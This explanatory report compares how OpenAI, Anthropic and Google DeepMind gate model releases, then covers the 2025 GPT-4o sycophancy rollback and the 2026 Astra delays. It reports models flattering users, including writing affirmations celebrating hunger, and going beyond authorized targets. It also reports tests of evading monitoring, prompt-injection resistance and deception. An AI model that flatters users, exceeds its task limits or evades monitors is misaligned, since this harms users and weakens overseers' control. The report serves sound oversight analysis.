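| Who is told | The board committee can demand reports; employees can request a summary; the public gets results for major launches | The board, the trust and staff; the public gets a redacted version | Governments, as an aim, if a model poses a serious risk that Google hasn't dealt with |

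Google DeepMind's rules are the vaguest about who has authority. The governance section is a single paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures." *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the document, calls this section thin and finds limited accountability to outsiders. The published text doesn't specify whose approval a release needs, though Google may have more precise rules internally.

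Anthropic's chief executive and scaling officer make the "ultimate determination" together, but the policy has no rule for disagreements between them. The officer's duties include approving relevant development and deployment decisions, so a refusal should presumably stop a launch. It would be better to settle this before a disagreement occurs.

### Advisers who can't delay a launch

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group to one-year terms, can reappoint them, and chooses the chair, who has the final say within the group. Leadership can also make decisions without the group's participation. OpenAI states that the group can't "filibuster," meaning it can't hold up a launch by withholding its advice.

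This rule prevents delays like those in the Philadelphia warfarin trial. But the hard stop in that trial changed what doctors did because they had to persuade a pharmacist whose job didn't depend on them. OpenAI's advisers have to persuade the person who can decline to reappoint them.

The board's Safety and Security Committee is the check on leadership. It can review decisions and demand information, but it has to learn about a disputed launch in time, because reversing the decision after launch can't undo what people have already done with the model. The framework gives the committee "visibility into processes" but doesn't require leadership to notify it each time they reject the group's advice.

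OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning for major launches, but it doesn't explicitly commit to disclosing when its advisers recommended something else. Outsiders don't know how often OpenAI overrules its advisory group, whereas hospitals know how often doctors override alerts, even if they don't know how often the doctors are right.

The advice also depends on the people who run the tests. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The advisory group keeps its role under the framework either way, but it would have less evidence for its advice if fewer people at the company assessed severe risks.

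### Asking for less because a rival does

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another company releases a model with High or Critical abilities and doesn't protect it as well. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also conclude that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its protections stronger than the other company's, and share information to back this up.

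The capability thresholds do not change. If a rival's model helps beginners make a known biological weapon and rarely refuses, an OpenAI model with the same ability would still count as High, but OpenAI could reduce the protections it requires for that level. The argument is that an attacker whom OpenAI turns away can use the rival's model, so OpenAI's strictest protections would then prevent less harm but still hinder honest researchers.

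OpenAI could weaken its safeguards considerably and still stay ahead of the rival. On an imaginary ten-point scale of protection, it could drop from 8 to 4 if the rival stood at 3. Other companies with the same clause could follow, and an attacker would then have several poorly protected models to try instead of one. If the rival later fixed its model, OpenAI's would be among the weakest until it restored its own safeguards. The condition about overall risk should rule out such a drop, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

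OpenAI can also take rivals into account without invoking this clause. When the advisory group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments," including models from other companies. OpenAI doesn't have to announce that this consideration was decisive. Google DeepMind likewise considers whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker protections.

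Anthropic is stricter about who can accept this argument. If it plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Of the rules in the three frameworks, this one most clearly prevents a chief executive from going ahead alone, because people outside management must approve the decision.

The trust's independence has limits, though. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's stock market filing as giving the founders lasting control through a special class of shares. On that reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

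### An alarm below the danger level

Google DeepMind defines Critical Capability Levels, the levels of ability at which a model without protections could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and sets "alert thresholds" below them. When it first announced the framework, Google DeepMind (2024) said it would run tests often enough to have warning before a model reached a critical level.

The right distance between the alarm and the danger level depends on how fast models improve. If a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80, and scores rise by 10 points between full assessments, an alarm at 70 gives just enough notice. If scores start rising by 20 points, one model could score 69 without triggering the alarm, and the next could score 89, which is already past the danger level. Google DeepMind therefore allows itself to test more often or adjust the alarm when progress speeds up.

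When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The plan usually centers on stronger protections, but it may include changing the alert threshold if the company finds that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level.

That can be sensible, as when Leuven's blood thinner alert needed a narrower search window. The danger is that the company moves the alarm closer to the critical level each time a model sets it off, until little distance is left. An outsider would struggle to notice, because the critical levels have no numbers. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches the critical level if it gives enough help with major attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale."

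The 2026 version also added lower tiers, called Tracked Capability Levels, for significant harms that fall short of severe. One covers models good enough at evading oversight that Google can't rule out that they could significantly undermine human control. Google periodically assesses the risks of a model at this tier, but doesn't require a safety case (a structured argument for why the risk is acceptable) as it does at a critical level.

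### Changing the gate

A company that finds a rule inconvenient can change it openly and then comply with the new one. Its records will contain no override, because the release complies with the rules in force at the time.

OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, so a model's ability to manipulate people no longer counted toward the framework's launch decision. OpenAI argued that the danger didn't fit its definition of severe harm and called for other measures, such as a ban on using its models for political campaigning. The same update moved nuclear and radiological risks down to a research category and gave safety drills a lower priority. OpenAI makes such changes through the same procedure as launch decisions, so the person who can override the gate can also change its rules, subject to the board.

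Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Some changes fixed problems. In 2024 it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six because the shorter one had led teams to run tests frequently instead of improving them. Other changes narrowed its commitments. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its main security standard had to withstand, reasoning that the danger came mostly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards and that few employees would be able to steal a model.

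These reasons may be good, but the company that gave them would also have had to meet the stricter standard. Anthropic at least needs its board's approval for each change and records it in a public log, which gives critics something specific to dispute.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

The largest change came on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic had described the earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. It now says of the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

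The company's main reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also described the rewrite as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

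One purpose of the original policy was to create urgency. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who helped develop the idea in 2023, if a company has declared that it's unsafe to train a model with a certain ability until certain protections exist, its staff have a strong reason to build those protections quickly. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic tries to keep this pressure with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals on which it grades its own progress. The goals aren't firm commitments, but Anthropic says it will try not to weaken them merely because it can't meet them.

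Critics objected that people had relied on the old promise. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter said that in years of conversations, Anthropic employees had never described the commitment as dependent on other companies. The commenter accepted that employees had always expected revisions, but called the move from an unconditional promise to a conditional one "massive." Anthropic's own account of the change supports this reading, since it describes the earlier policy as promising to keep risk acceptable "without regard to" what other developers did.

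*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, is more sympathetic. GovAI would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make commitments it won't keep, and it welcomes the new reports. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and it notes that the system still relies largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

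The new policy still includes two promises to delay. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model above its threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It will also delay if necessary to match competitors that all have strong protections. Both promises depend on knowing what competitors are doing, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether the promises apply.

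### A threshold met on a forecast

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as saying it relied on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress." Anthropic had not observed the required acceleration in its current models. A day earlier, it had reported that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

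The policy allows this. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes the pace of AI progress doubling, or expects it to double, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the increase and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, a normal year multiplies a measure of computing power and efficiency by 9, so a year at double speed multiplies it by 81.

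Acting on a forecast, like acting on an early sepsis alert, lets a company respond sooner. By the time test results show faster progress, the research behind it has already happened. Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent applies only after AI has substantially sped up progress. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

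Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page document, the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low," but with less confidence, partly because its best tests had become too easy for its models.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report with access to the unredacted text. According to Zinner, METR thought the public version understated the acceleration and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version's figures. In Anthropic's example, that would mean multiplying by about 76 in a year instead of 81, a gap that is probably smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations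 leaned toward thinking it had not.

Anthropic had reworded this threshold on July 8, a week before that date, to clarify that it would not be met if progress was steady or slowing overall, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Four months later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. This counts against the idea that it was trying to avoid meeting it, though the timing of the rewording looks awkward.

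Meeting the threshold doesn't stop development. Anthropic's plans for this stage include logging all critical development work, using AI to search the logs for threats from employees and AI systems, and pursuing ambitious security research. Anthropic must also get an outside review of any Risk Report that covers a model above the threshold and has significant redactions. It's unclear whether a forecast about future models triggers that duty for current ones.

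Outside review comes too late to act as a gate. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, but Anthropic doesn't have to wait for their comments. They can still improve the public record. After reviewing the February report, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the published version.

### A test that skipped the safety board

All of these procedures take effect only if someone starts them. In 2022, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases. Kevin Roose reported in the *New York Times* in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India that year without the board's prior approval. Microsoft first denied the account and then confirmed it. In *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey writes that OpenAI's independent directors heard about the breach from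 an employee, not from the company's leaders.

An override log would have contained nothing unusual, because the board never received a request it could refuse. To find such cases, a company has to compare the models people are using with the list of approvals.

A release gate also needs a clear rule about what counts as a release. OpenAI's current framework covers every frontier model it plans to deploy externally and major new agents used only inside the company. The advisory group settles unclear cases. The framework's list of examples doesn't mention tests by a partner company. Google DeepMind can skip its full assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, but only if its governance function accepts the remaining risk. The exemption is therefore a decision that someone can record and review.

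### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets companies set their own thresholds. A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it sets and assesses them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the state trusts companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own risk management, and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but it doesn't have to use any.

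New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

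The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories define measurable risk tiers in advance and agree not to proceed with a model whose risks they find unacceptable. They must give the AI Office their framework and any updates. For the most capable models, they also agree to use independent evaluators unless a similar model has already proved safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

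These rules make it riskier to break a published framework than to rewrite it. Under SB 53, a company that ignores its own threshold can face a penalty, while one that raises the threshold first mainly has to publish its reasons.

Companies can also keep their legal promises separate from their broader ones. OpenAI (2026) has its Frontier Governance Framework for regulators and says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and handles legal requirements in other documents. An executive could therefore depart from a broader promise without necessarily breaking the law.

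## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: testers' doubts and good metrics

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. Some of its testers had said before launch that the model felt wrong, but OpenAI went ahead because the test scores were good and the users who tried the model liked it. It withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's formal launch procedure deals with severe harms such as biological weapons, so it didn't cover complaints about the model's manner.

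### What users saw

AI researchers call this behavior sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell people what they want to hear even when it is false or bad for them. OpenAI published two accounts of the episode. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* is a short explanation from the week of the withdrawal. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025, describes the training and the launch decision in much more detail.

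OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and that night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

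The model's replies ranged from silly to dangerous. When a user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT wrote. OpenAI reported that the model had also fueled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

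### How training tipped the balance

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data.

OpenAI found that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new signal probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

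A made-up example shows how individually harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 6 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the thumbs signal counts for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.6 to 6.6. The flattering answer scores higher only when that share passes 40%. Two changes that each add 15 percentage points would look fine when tested separately, but together they would raise the share to 50%, and the model would learn to flatter.

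### What the checks found

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (tests without real users) | Math, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model comes across in conversation | Some testers said it felt "slightly off" |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide | Among the best of the candidate versions |
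| A/B test (some users get the new version, others the old) | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, preferences, usage | Users liked it |

The result for the safety evaluations comes from Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and the rest from OpenAI. Only the safety evaluations could block a launch. None of the checks before release specifically tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022.

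OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It launched the update and later wrote that this was "the wrong call."

The two accounts differ on how much the testers knew. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found this version too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. The testers' warning was too vague to act on if OpenAI is right, but if the employees are right, the team had identified the problem and couldn't stop the launch.

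OpenAI and the *Times* also disagree about the order of the checks. OpenAI lists the A/B test last, while the *Times* puts the tone team's review after it. If the *Times* is right, the testers were objecting to a version that had already won the A/B test. Brigham's doctors got their drug warnings at a similarly bad moment, when they were about to sign a finished order.

### Why the user test was weak evidence

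The developer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the testers. This is a fair criticism, but the A/B test also had a more specific flaw. OpenAI had both trained and judged the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to flatter would do well on that test because of the fault that worried the testers.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 updates are sycophantic, and that users like 9 of those 10 and 72 of the 90 sound ones. Of the 81 updates that users like, 9 are sycophantic, or 11%. OpenAI learns almost nothing from the good result, since the risk was already 10%. Suppose also that, of these 81, testers doubt 6 of the 9 sycophantic updates and 12 of the 72 sound ones. Of the 18 updates that users like but testers doubt, 6 are sycophantic, so the risk for such an update is 33%, three times as high.

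The numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies to any gate that combines several results. A good result should reassure people only if a model with the suspected fault would probably have done worse. The offline evaluations had the same weakness, because a sycophantic model can still be excellent at math.

### A doubt that nobody had to resolve

OpenAI's staff noticed the testers' doubts, discussed them and decided that the good metrics mattered more. Alert fatigue doesn't explain this decision. GPT-4o had received five major updates in about a year, so nobody was dismissing hundreds of warnings a day.

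The testers' warning had no severity level. "Slightly off" could mean too many exclamation marks or a model that praises starvation, and these call for very different responses. The warning also didn't tell anyone what to check, whereas even a poor drug alert in a hospital names the two drugs. OpenAI doesn't describe any rule for how many testers had to object, or how strongly, before a launch would be delayed. Neither account describes anyone who had to find the cause of the doubts and report back before the decision.

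The A/B test, by contrast, produced figures directly comparable with the previous version's. According to four employees, users were more likely to return daily to the new version, and the product team had come to treat daily and weekly return rates as an important measure. Anyone arguing for a delay would have had to cite an impression against a number the company was trying to raise.

### What OpenAI promised

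In its May account, OpenAI committed to treating behavior problems, including deception, unreliability and personality issues, as reasons to block a launch. It would act on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good." It promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, and let volunteers try some updates early. The company had not formally announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle, so it also promised to explain future updates and their known limitations.

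Withdrawing the update only partly fixed the problem. The *Times* reports that OpenAI went back to its late March version, which had gains in math, science and coding that the company wanted to keep. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, asked what sycophancy tests would have shown if the company had run them. A test that only compared each update with the one before might have missed a gradual rise, since the March version was already too flattering.

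GPT-4o remained available to some users until February 13, 2026. Silberling (2026), in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*, reported that it still scored highest for sycophancy among OpenAI's models at that point.

### Whether it kept the promises

OpenAI has widened its tests. In October 2025, it described work with more than 170 mental health experts and introduced new tests for sensitive conversations. By the release of GPT-5.1, its standard safety review before launch included tests for mental health, which cover conversations in which a user may be delusional, and for emotional reliance, which cover unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. Both overlap with sycophancy, but a model could pass them and still praise a terrible business plan.

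A broader set of tests measures how well models follow the Model Spec, including its guidance on personality and tone. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Instant 82% and GPT-5.3 Instant 84%. This is progress, but an overall average can hide a problem with one kind of conversation. For example, in a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic reports that its model Claude showed sycophantic behavior in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and calls these two subjects exceptions.

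OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, include less about sycophancy than the 2025 promises might suggest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6* (2026), which cover new default models for ChatGPT, have sections on mental health, false statements and several other subjects, but none on sycophancy or testers' impressions. OpenAI may test for sycophancy internally, but outsiders can't tell from these cards how a new default model scored or whether any testers had doubts.

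The August 2026 card for GPT-5.6 also describes a decision similar to the one from 2025. OpenAI had simulated users hold long, difficult conversations with each model, then counted the replies that broke its safety policies. The table converts OpenAI's scores into the share of replies that broke those policies.

| Subject | GPT-5.5 Instant, original | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
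|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| Emotional reliance | 3.5% | 1.1% | 3.9% |
| Self-harm | 16.1% | 3.3% | 9.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol gave bad replies about self-harm three times as often as the model it was replacing, and OpenAI called the increase statistically significant. OpenAI launched the model anyway, because experiments with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses.

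That is better evidence than OpenAI had in 2025, when it relied on whether users liked the model. This time it looked for the harm itself and published the bad result. The simulated conversations are also deliberately hard, so ordinary users would see far fewer bad replies. But crises are rare. The *Times* reports an OpenAI estimate that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. An experiment with 100,000 users would include about 70 such people and could easily miss a moderate increase in bad replies to them. The card doesn't give the size of OpenAI's experiment.

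OpenAI said it would keep monitoring after the launch and investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed. Boston doctors who overrode drug alerts made similar promises and often didn't keep them. There is some sign that OpenAI follows up. It had made nearly the same promise in May, and the June update then cut bad replies about self-harm from 14.8% to 3.3%. OpenAI doesn't say in the cards whether the monitoring led to that improvement.

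A newer method could show how a model behaves in ordinary use before release. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took past conversations with the users' identities removed, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and used software to label the results. Applied to sycophancy, this method would have measured how often the April model flattered users, regardless of whether they liked it.

OpenAI's alignment tests can now block a model, at least internally. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that Astra had to pass before staff could use it widely. The card's alignment tests mainly concern models that deceive users or get around restrictions, rather than flattery, but they show that OpenAI can turn a concern about behavior into a gate.

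### Lawsuits and commercial pressure

The promise to overrule good metrics is hardest to keep when usage is falling short. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating than GPT-4o, and some users found it cold. That October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by year's end, according to the *Times*. Altman said ChatGPT could be friendlier again because OpenAI had reduced the serious mental health risks. But training models to be warm can bring back the original problem by making them more sycophantic, and can also make them less accurate, according to a *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher cited in *Pander Score* (2026).

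On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states cite some models' sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement. Private plaintiffs have filed more than a dozen other suits with one advocacy group's help, and a single California proceeding now combines many of them. In July, Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026) reported that a jury would hear one of the best-known cases, brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide.

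These suits are weak evidence about the launch promises because their allegations have yet to be decided in court and cover much more than the April update. Raine, for example, began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March 2025, before that update. The trials could still reveal internal messages about who raised concerns and who overruled them.

### Can outsiders measure sycophancy?

Independent tests are not precise enough to settle whether OpenAI has fixed the problem. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes one of them, SycEval, in which the model answers a question and the tester then disagrees in four increasingly forceful ways, from a simple objection to one with a citation. The score is how often the model drops a correct answer for a wrong one. Another test checks whether the model's opinions on politics and philosophy shift toward the user's.

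*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found that incidental details affect SycEval's results. Models gave in more or less often depending on where the prompt placed an instruction about answer format, and such a detail can determine which of two models looks more sycophantic. Every model in the study gave in to some extent at every level of pressure, so the problem is real, but small differences between models mean little. A company would need to standardize the test's wording before basing a launch threshold on such a score.

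### The case against a veto for testers

This episode alone doesn't show that OpenAI should have listened to its testers, because people remember the doubts that turned out to be right, and OpenAI hasn't published how often testers dislike an update that later proves harmless. Every change in a model's style will bother someone. In the earlier example, testers doubted 18 updates, and 12 of those were sound.

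Individual vetoes would make this much worse. If each of ten testers independently objects to 10% of sound updates, vetoes would block 65% of those updates. Requiring at least three objections would reduce that to 7%. If each tester objects to half of the sycophantic updates, the same rule would stop about 95% of them. Real testers talk to one another and share tastes, so their opinions aren't independent and the rule would work less well than this.

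OpenAI also had options between a veto and a launch. It could have asked the testers which replies felt wrong, written a few dozen similar prompts, and had other people compare the old and new models' answers without knowing which was which. That might have taken a day or two. If there is a one-in-three chance that the update is sycophantic, a delay is worthwhile when releasing a bad update does more than twice as much harm as holding up a good one. Briefly delaying a routine change to a chatbot that 500 million people use does very little harm.

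## OpenAI's Astra models in 2026: one release delayed, one withheld

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. In 2026, it held back two models after worrying test results. It delayed GPT-6 Astra in August because of the model's hacking ability, then released it in September with stronger protections. Later that month, it withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was worse at staying within the limits of its tasks. OpenAI's release gate can therefore stop a release, but the company set the standard itself and decided whether each model met it.

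The September 28 and October 3 entries below come from news reports, and the rest come from OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 7 | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and pauses some internal work |
| August 18 | It describes a wider slowdown, including a two-week pause in some training |
| September 1 | It announces that Astra does meet the Critical threshold |
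| September 3 | It launches GPT-6 Astra |
| September 28 | The *Wall Street Journal* reports that OpenAI is holding back GPT-6.1 Astra |
| October 3 | David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, explains his resignation in an essay |
| October 26 | OpenAI publishes a safety report for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra |
| November 17 | It publishes the safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra |

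### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

OpenAI's framework gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. One is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, at every level of severity, without human help. The other is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

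When OpenAI acted, it had not shown that Astra could do either. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), tests over the previous few days had revealed a significant advance in programming and hacking. Based on these tests and expert assessments, the company concluded that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability, and it announced this the next day.

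This precautionary trigger closes a gate much earlier than one that requires proof of danger. Suppose the first tests leave a company 40% sure that a model is Critical. A rule that tightens security only when the company is 95% sure the model is Critical would let work continue under ordinary security, while a rule that tightens security unless the company is 95% sure the model is *not* Critical would take effect at once.

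Under the rule for sepsis alerts, the precautionary version is better when a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm. Suppose a day of needless restrictions does 1 unit of harm, and a day of work on a Critical model without proper security does 10. If there is a 40% chance that the model is Critical, the expected harm is 4 units a day for carrying on and 0.6 for restricting the work. Over the 25 days OpenAI took to get from "cannot rule out" to a firm finding, the totals would be 100 and 15.

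The two rules also lead to different decisions when a test is too crude to settle the question. A rule that requires proof of danger lets the model through, while a precautionary rule holds it back. The precautionary rule therefore gives developers who want to release a model a reason to build better tests.

The drawback is the same as with an oversensitive hospital alert. As models improve, a company may be unable to rule out danger for any of them, and if the trigger fires every time, people can't use it to identify which model needs the most attention. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) said the company was "treating" all three models in that family as High in both cybersecurity and biology, including the fastest and cheapest one.

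A precautionary label can also turn into a finding. By August, OpenAI was describing the largest of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, as "assessed at" the High threshold. For Astra, it kept doubt and finding separate, announcing the first in August and the second in September. Separate records make it possible to count how many precautionary alarms prove correct. OpenAI judged this one correct, but one case can't show how often such alarms are right.

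### How much work stopped

In August, OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules, such as a requirement to run the model in an isolated environment with limited network access. OpenAI reported on August 18 that a significant number of these tasks were still on hold and that it was moving safety research to the new environments first. It had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run remained on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. The company said the cost and delays to its research were great.

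It's hard to tell how much of this the Astra finding caused, because OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face breach. Immediately after the breach, it had stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. Some of the slowdown would probably have happened even if Astra had scored badly on every hacking test.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the delay as possibly the first public example of a leading company slowing a model specifically over hacking concerns. OpenAI had said from the start that it would eventually release Astra, so the decision was about timing and protections, which the framework allows.

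Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic, by contrast, had insisted days before OpenAI's announcement that its safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down. The two companies had different models and may both have been right, but each was judging its own safety measures.

### A gate before internal use

The Hugging Face breach, which did not involve Astra, happened during OpenAI's own work, so a check at launch would not have prevented it. Fortune (2026) reports that the breach involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

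OpenAI has since added an earlier gate, which it calls a "blocking alignment evaluation," to test whether a model does what people intend and respects their limits. A new Astra model has to pass the evaluation before OpenAI uses it internally. OpenAI then restricts the model's use for an initial period before making it more widely available to staff as a coding agent, a program that writes and runs code with little supervision.

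An engineer who wants to use the model can't get around this, but senior managers may be able to. The safety overview OpenAI published at launch gives no passing score and doesn't specify whether anyone can grant an exception.

OpenAI lists several alignment tests in Astra's system card. Some test whether the model obeys warnings and an automatic reviewer, and others test whether it deceives users about its coding. The UK government's AI Security Institute and the outside evaluator Apollo Research also ran tests. The blocking evaluation may not use exactly the same tests.

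### The results at launch

OpenAI found on September 1 that Astra could discover unknown flaws and develop attacks on many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step," in the words of Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), this was the first time any model had posed a Critical risk under the framework.

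The protections included a soft stop and a hard stop. If the software flagged an action in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, it might ask the user to review the action. If the model was running inside another company's product, the task would stop.

OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organizations on September 3, then to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers over the following days. This left little time to learn from the first group.

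The table shows the launch results most relevant to whether Astra would stay under control.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Went beyond the authorized target when a task was difficult or impossible | 48% | 0% |
| Resisted hidden instructions in web pages and other outside content | 96.23% | 99.79% |
| Flags for more serious misbehavior in 54,000 simulated coding tasks | Baseline | About half as many |
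| Ability to avoid detection when told to evade monitoring | Lower | Higher |

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the first result as evidence that people can delegate work to Astra with more confidence. OpenAI designed that test after the Hugging Face breach and ran Sol without its usual safeguards. The fall from 48% to 0% is a big improvement, but if the test had 100 cases, for example, the true rate could still be about 3%.

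OpenAI added a similar caution six days after launch, when it revised the card to explain which tests it had built after training and how one of them related to the training and the breach. That relationship matters because a model can do well on a test that resembles its training and still misbehave elsewhere. OpenAI also warned that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings." The revision would have been more useful on September 3, when people were deciding how far to trust the model.

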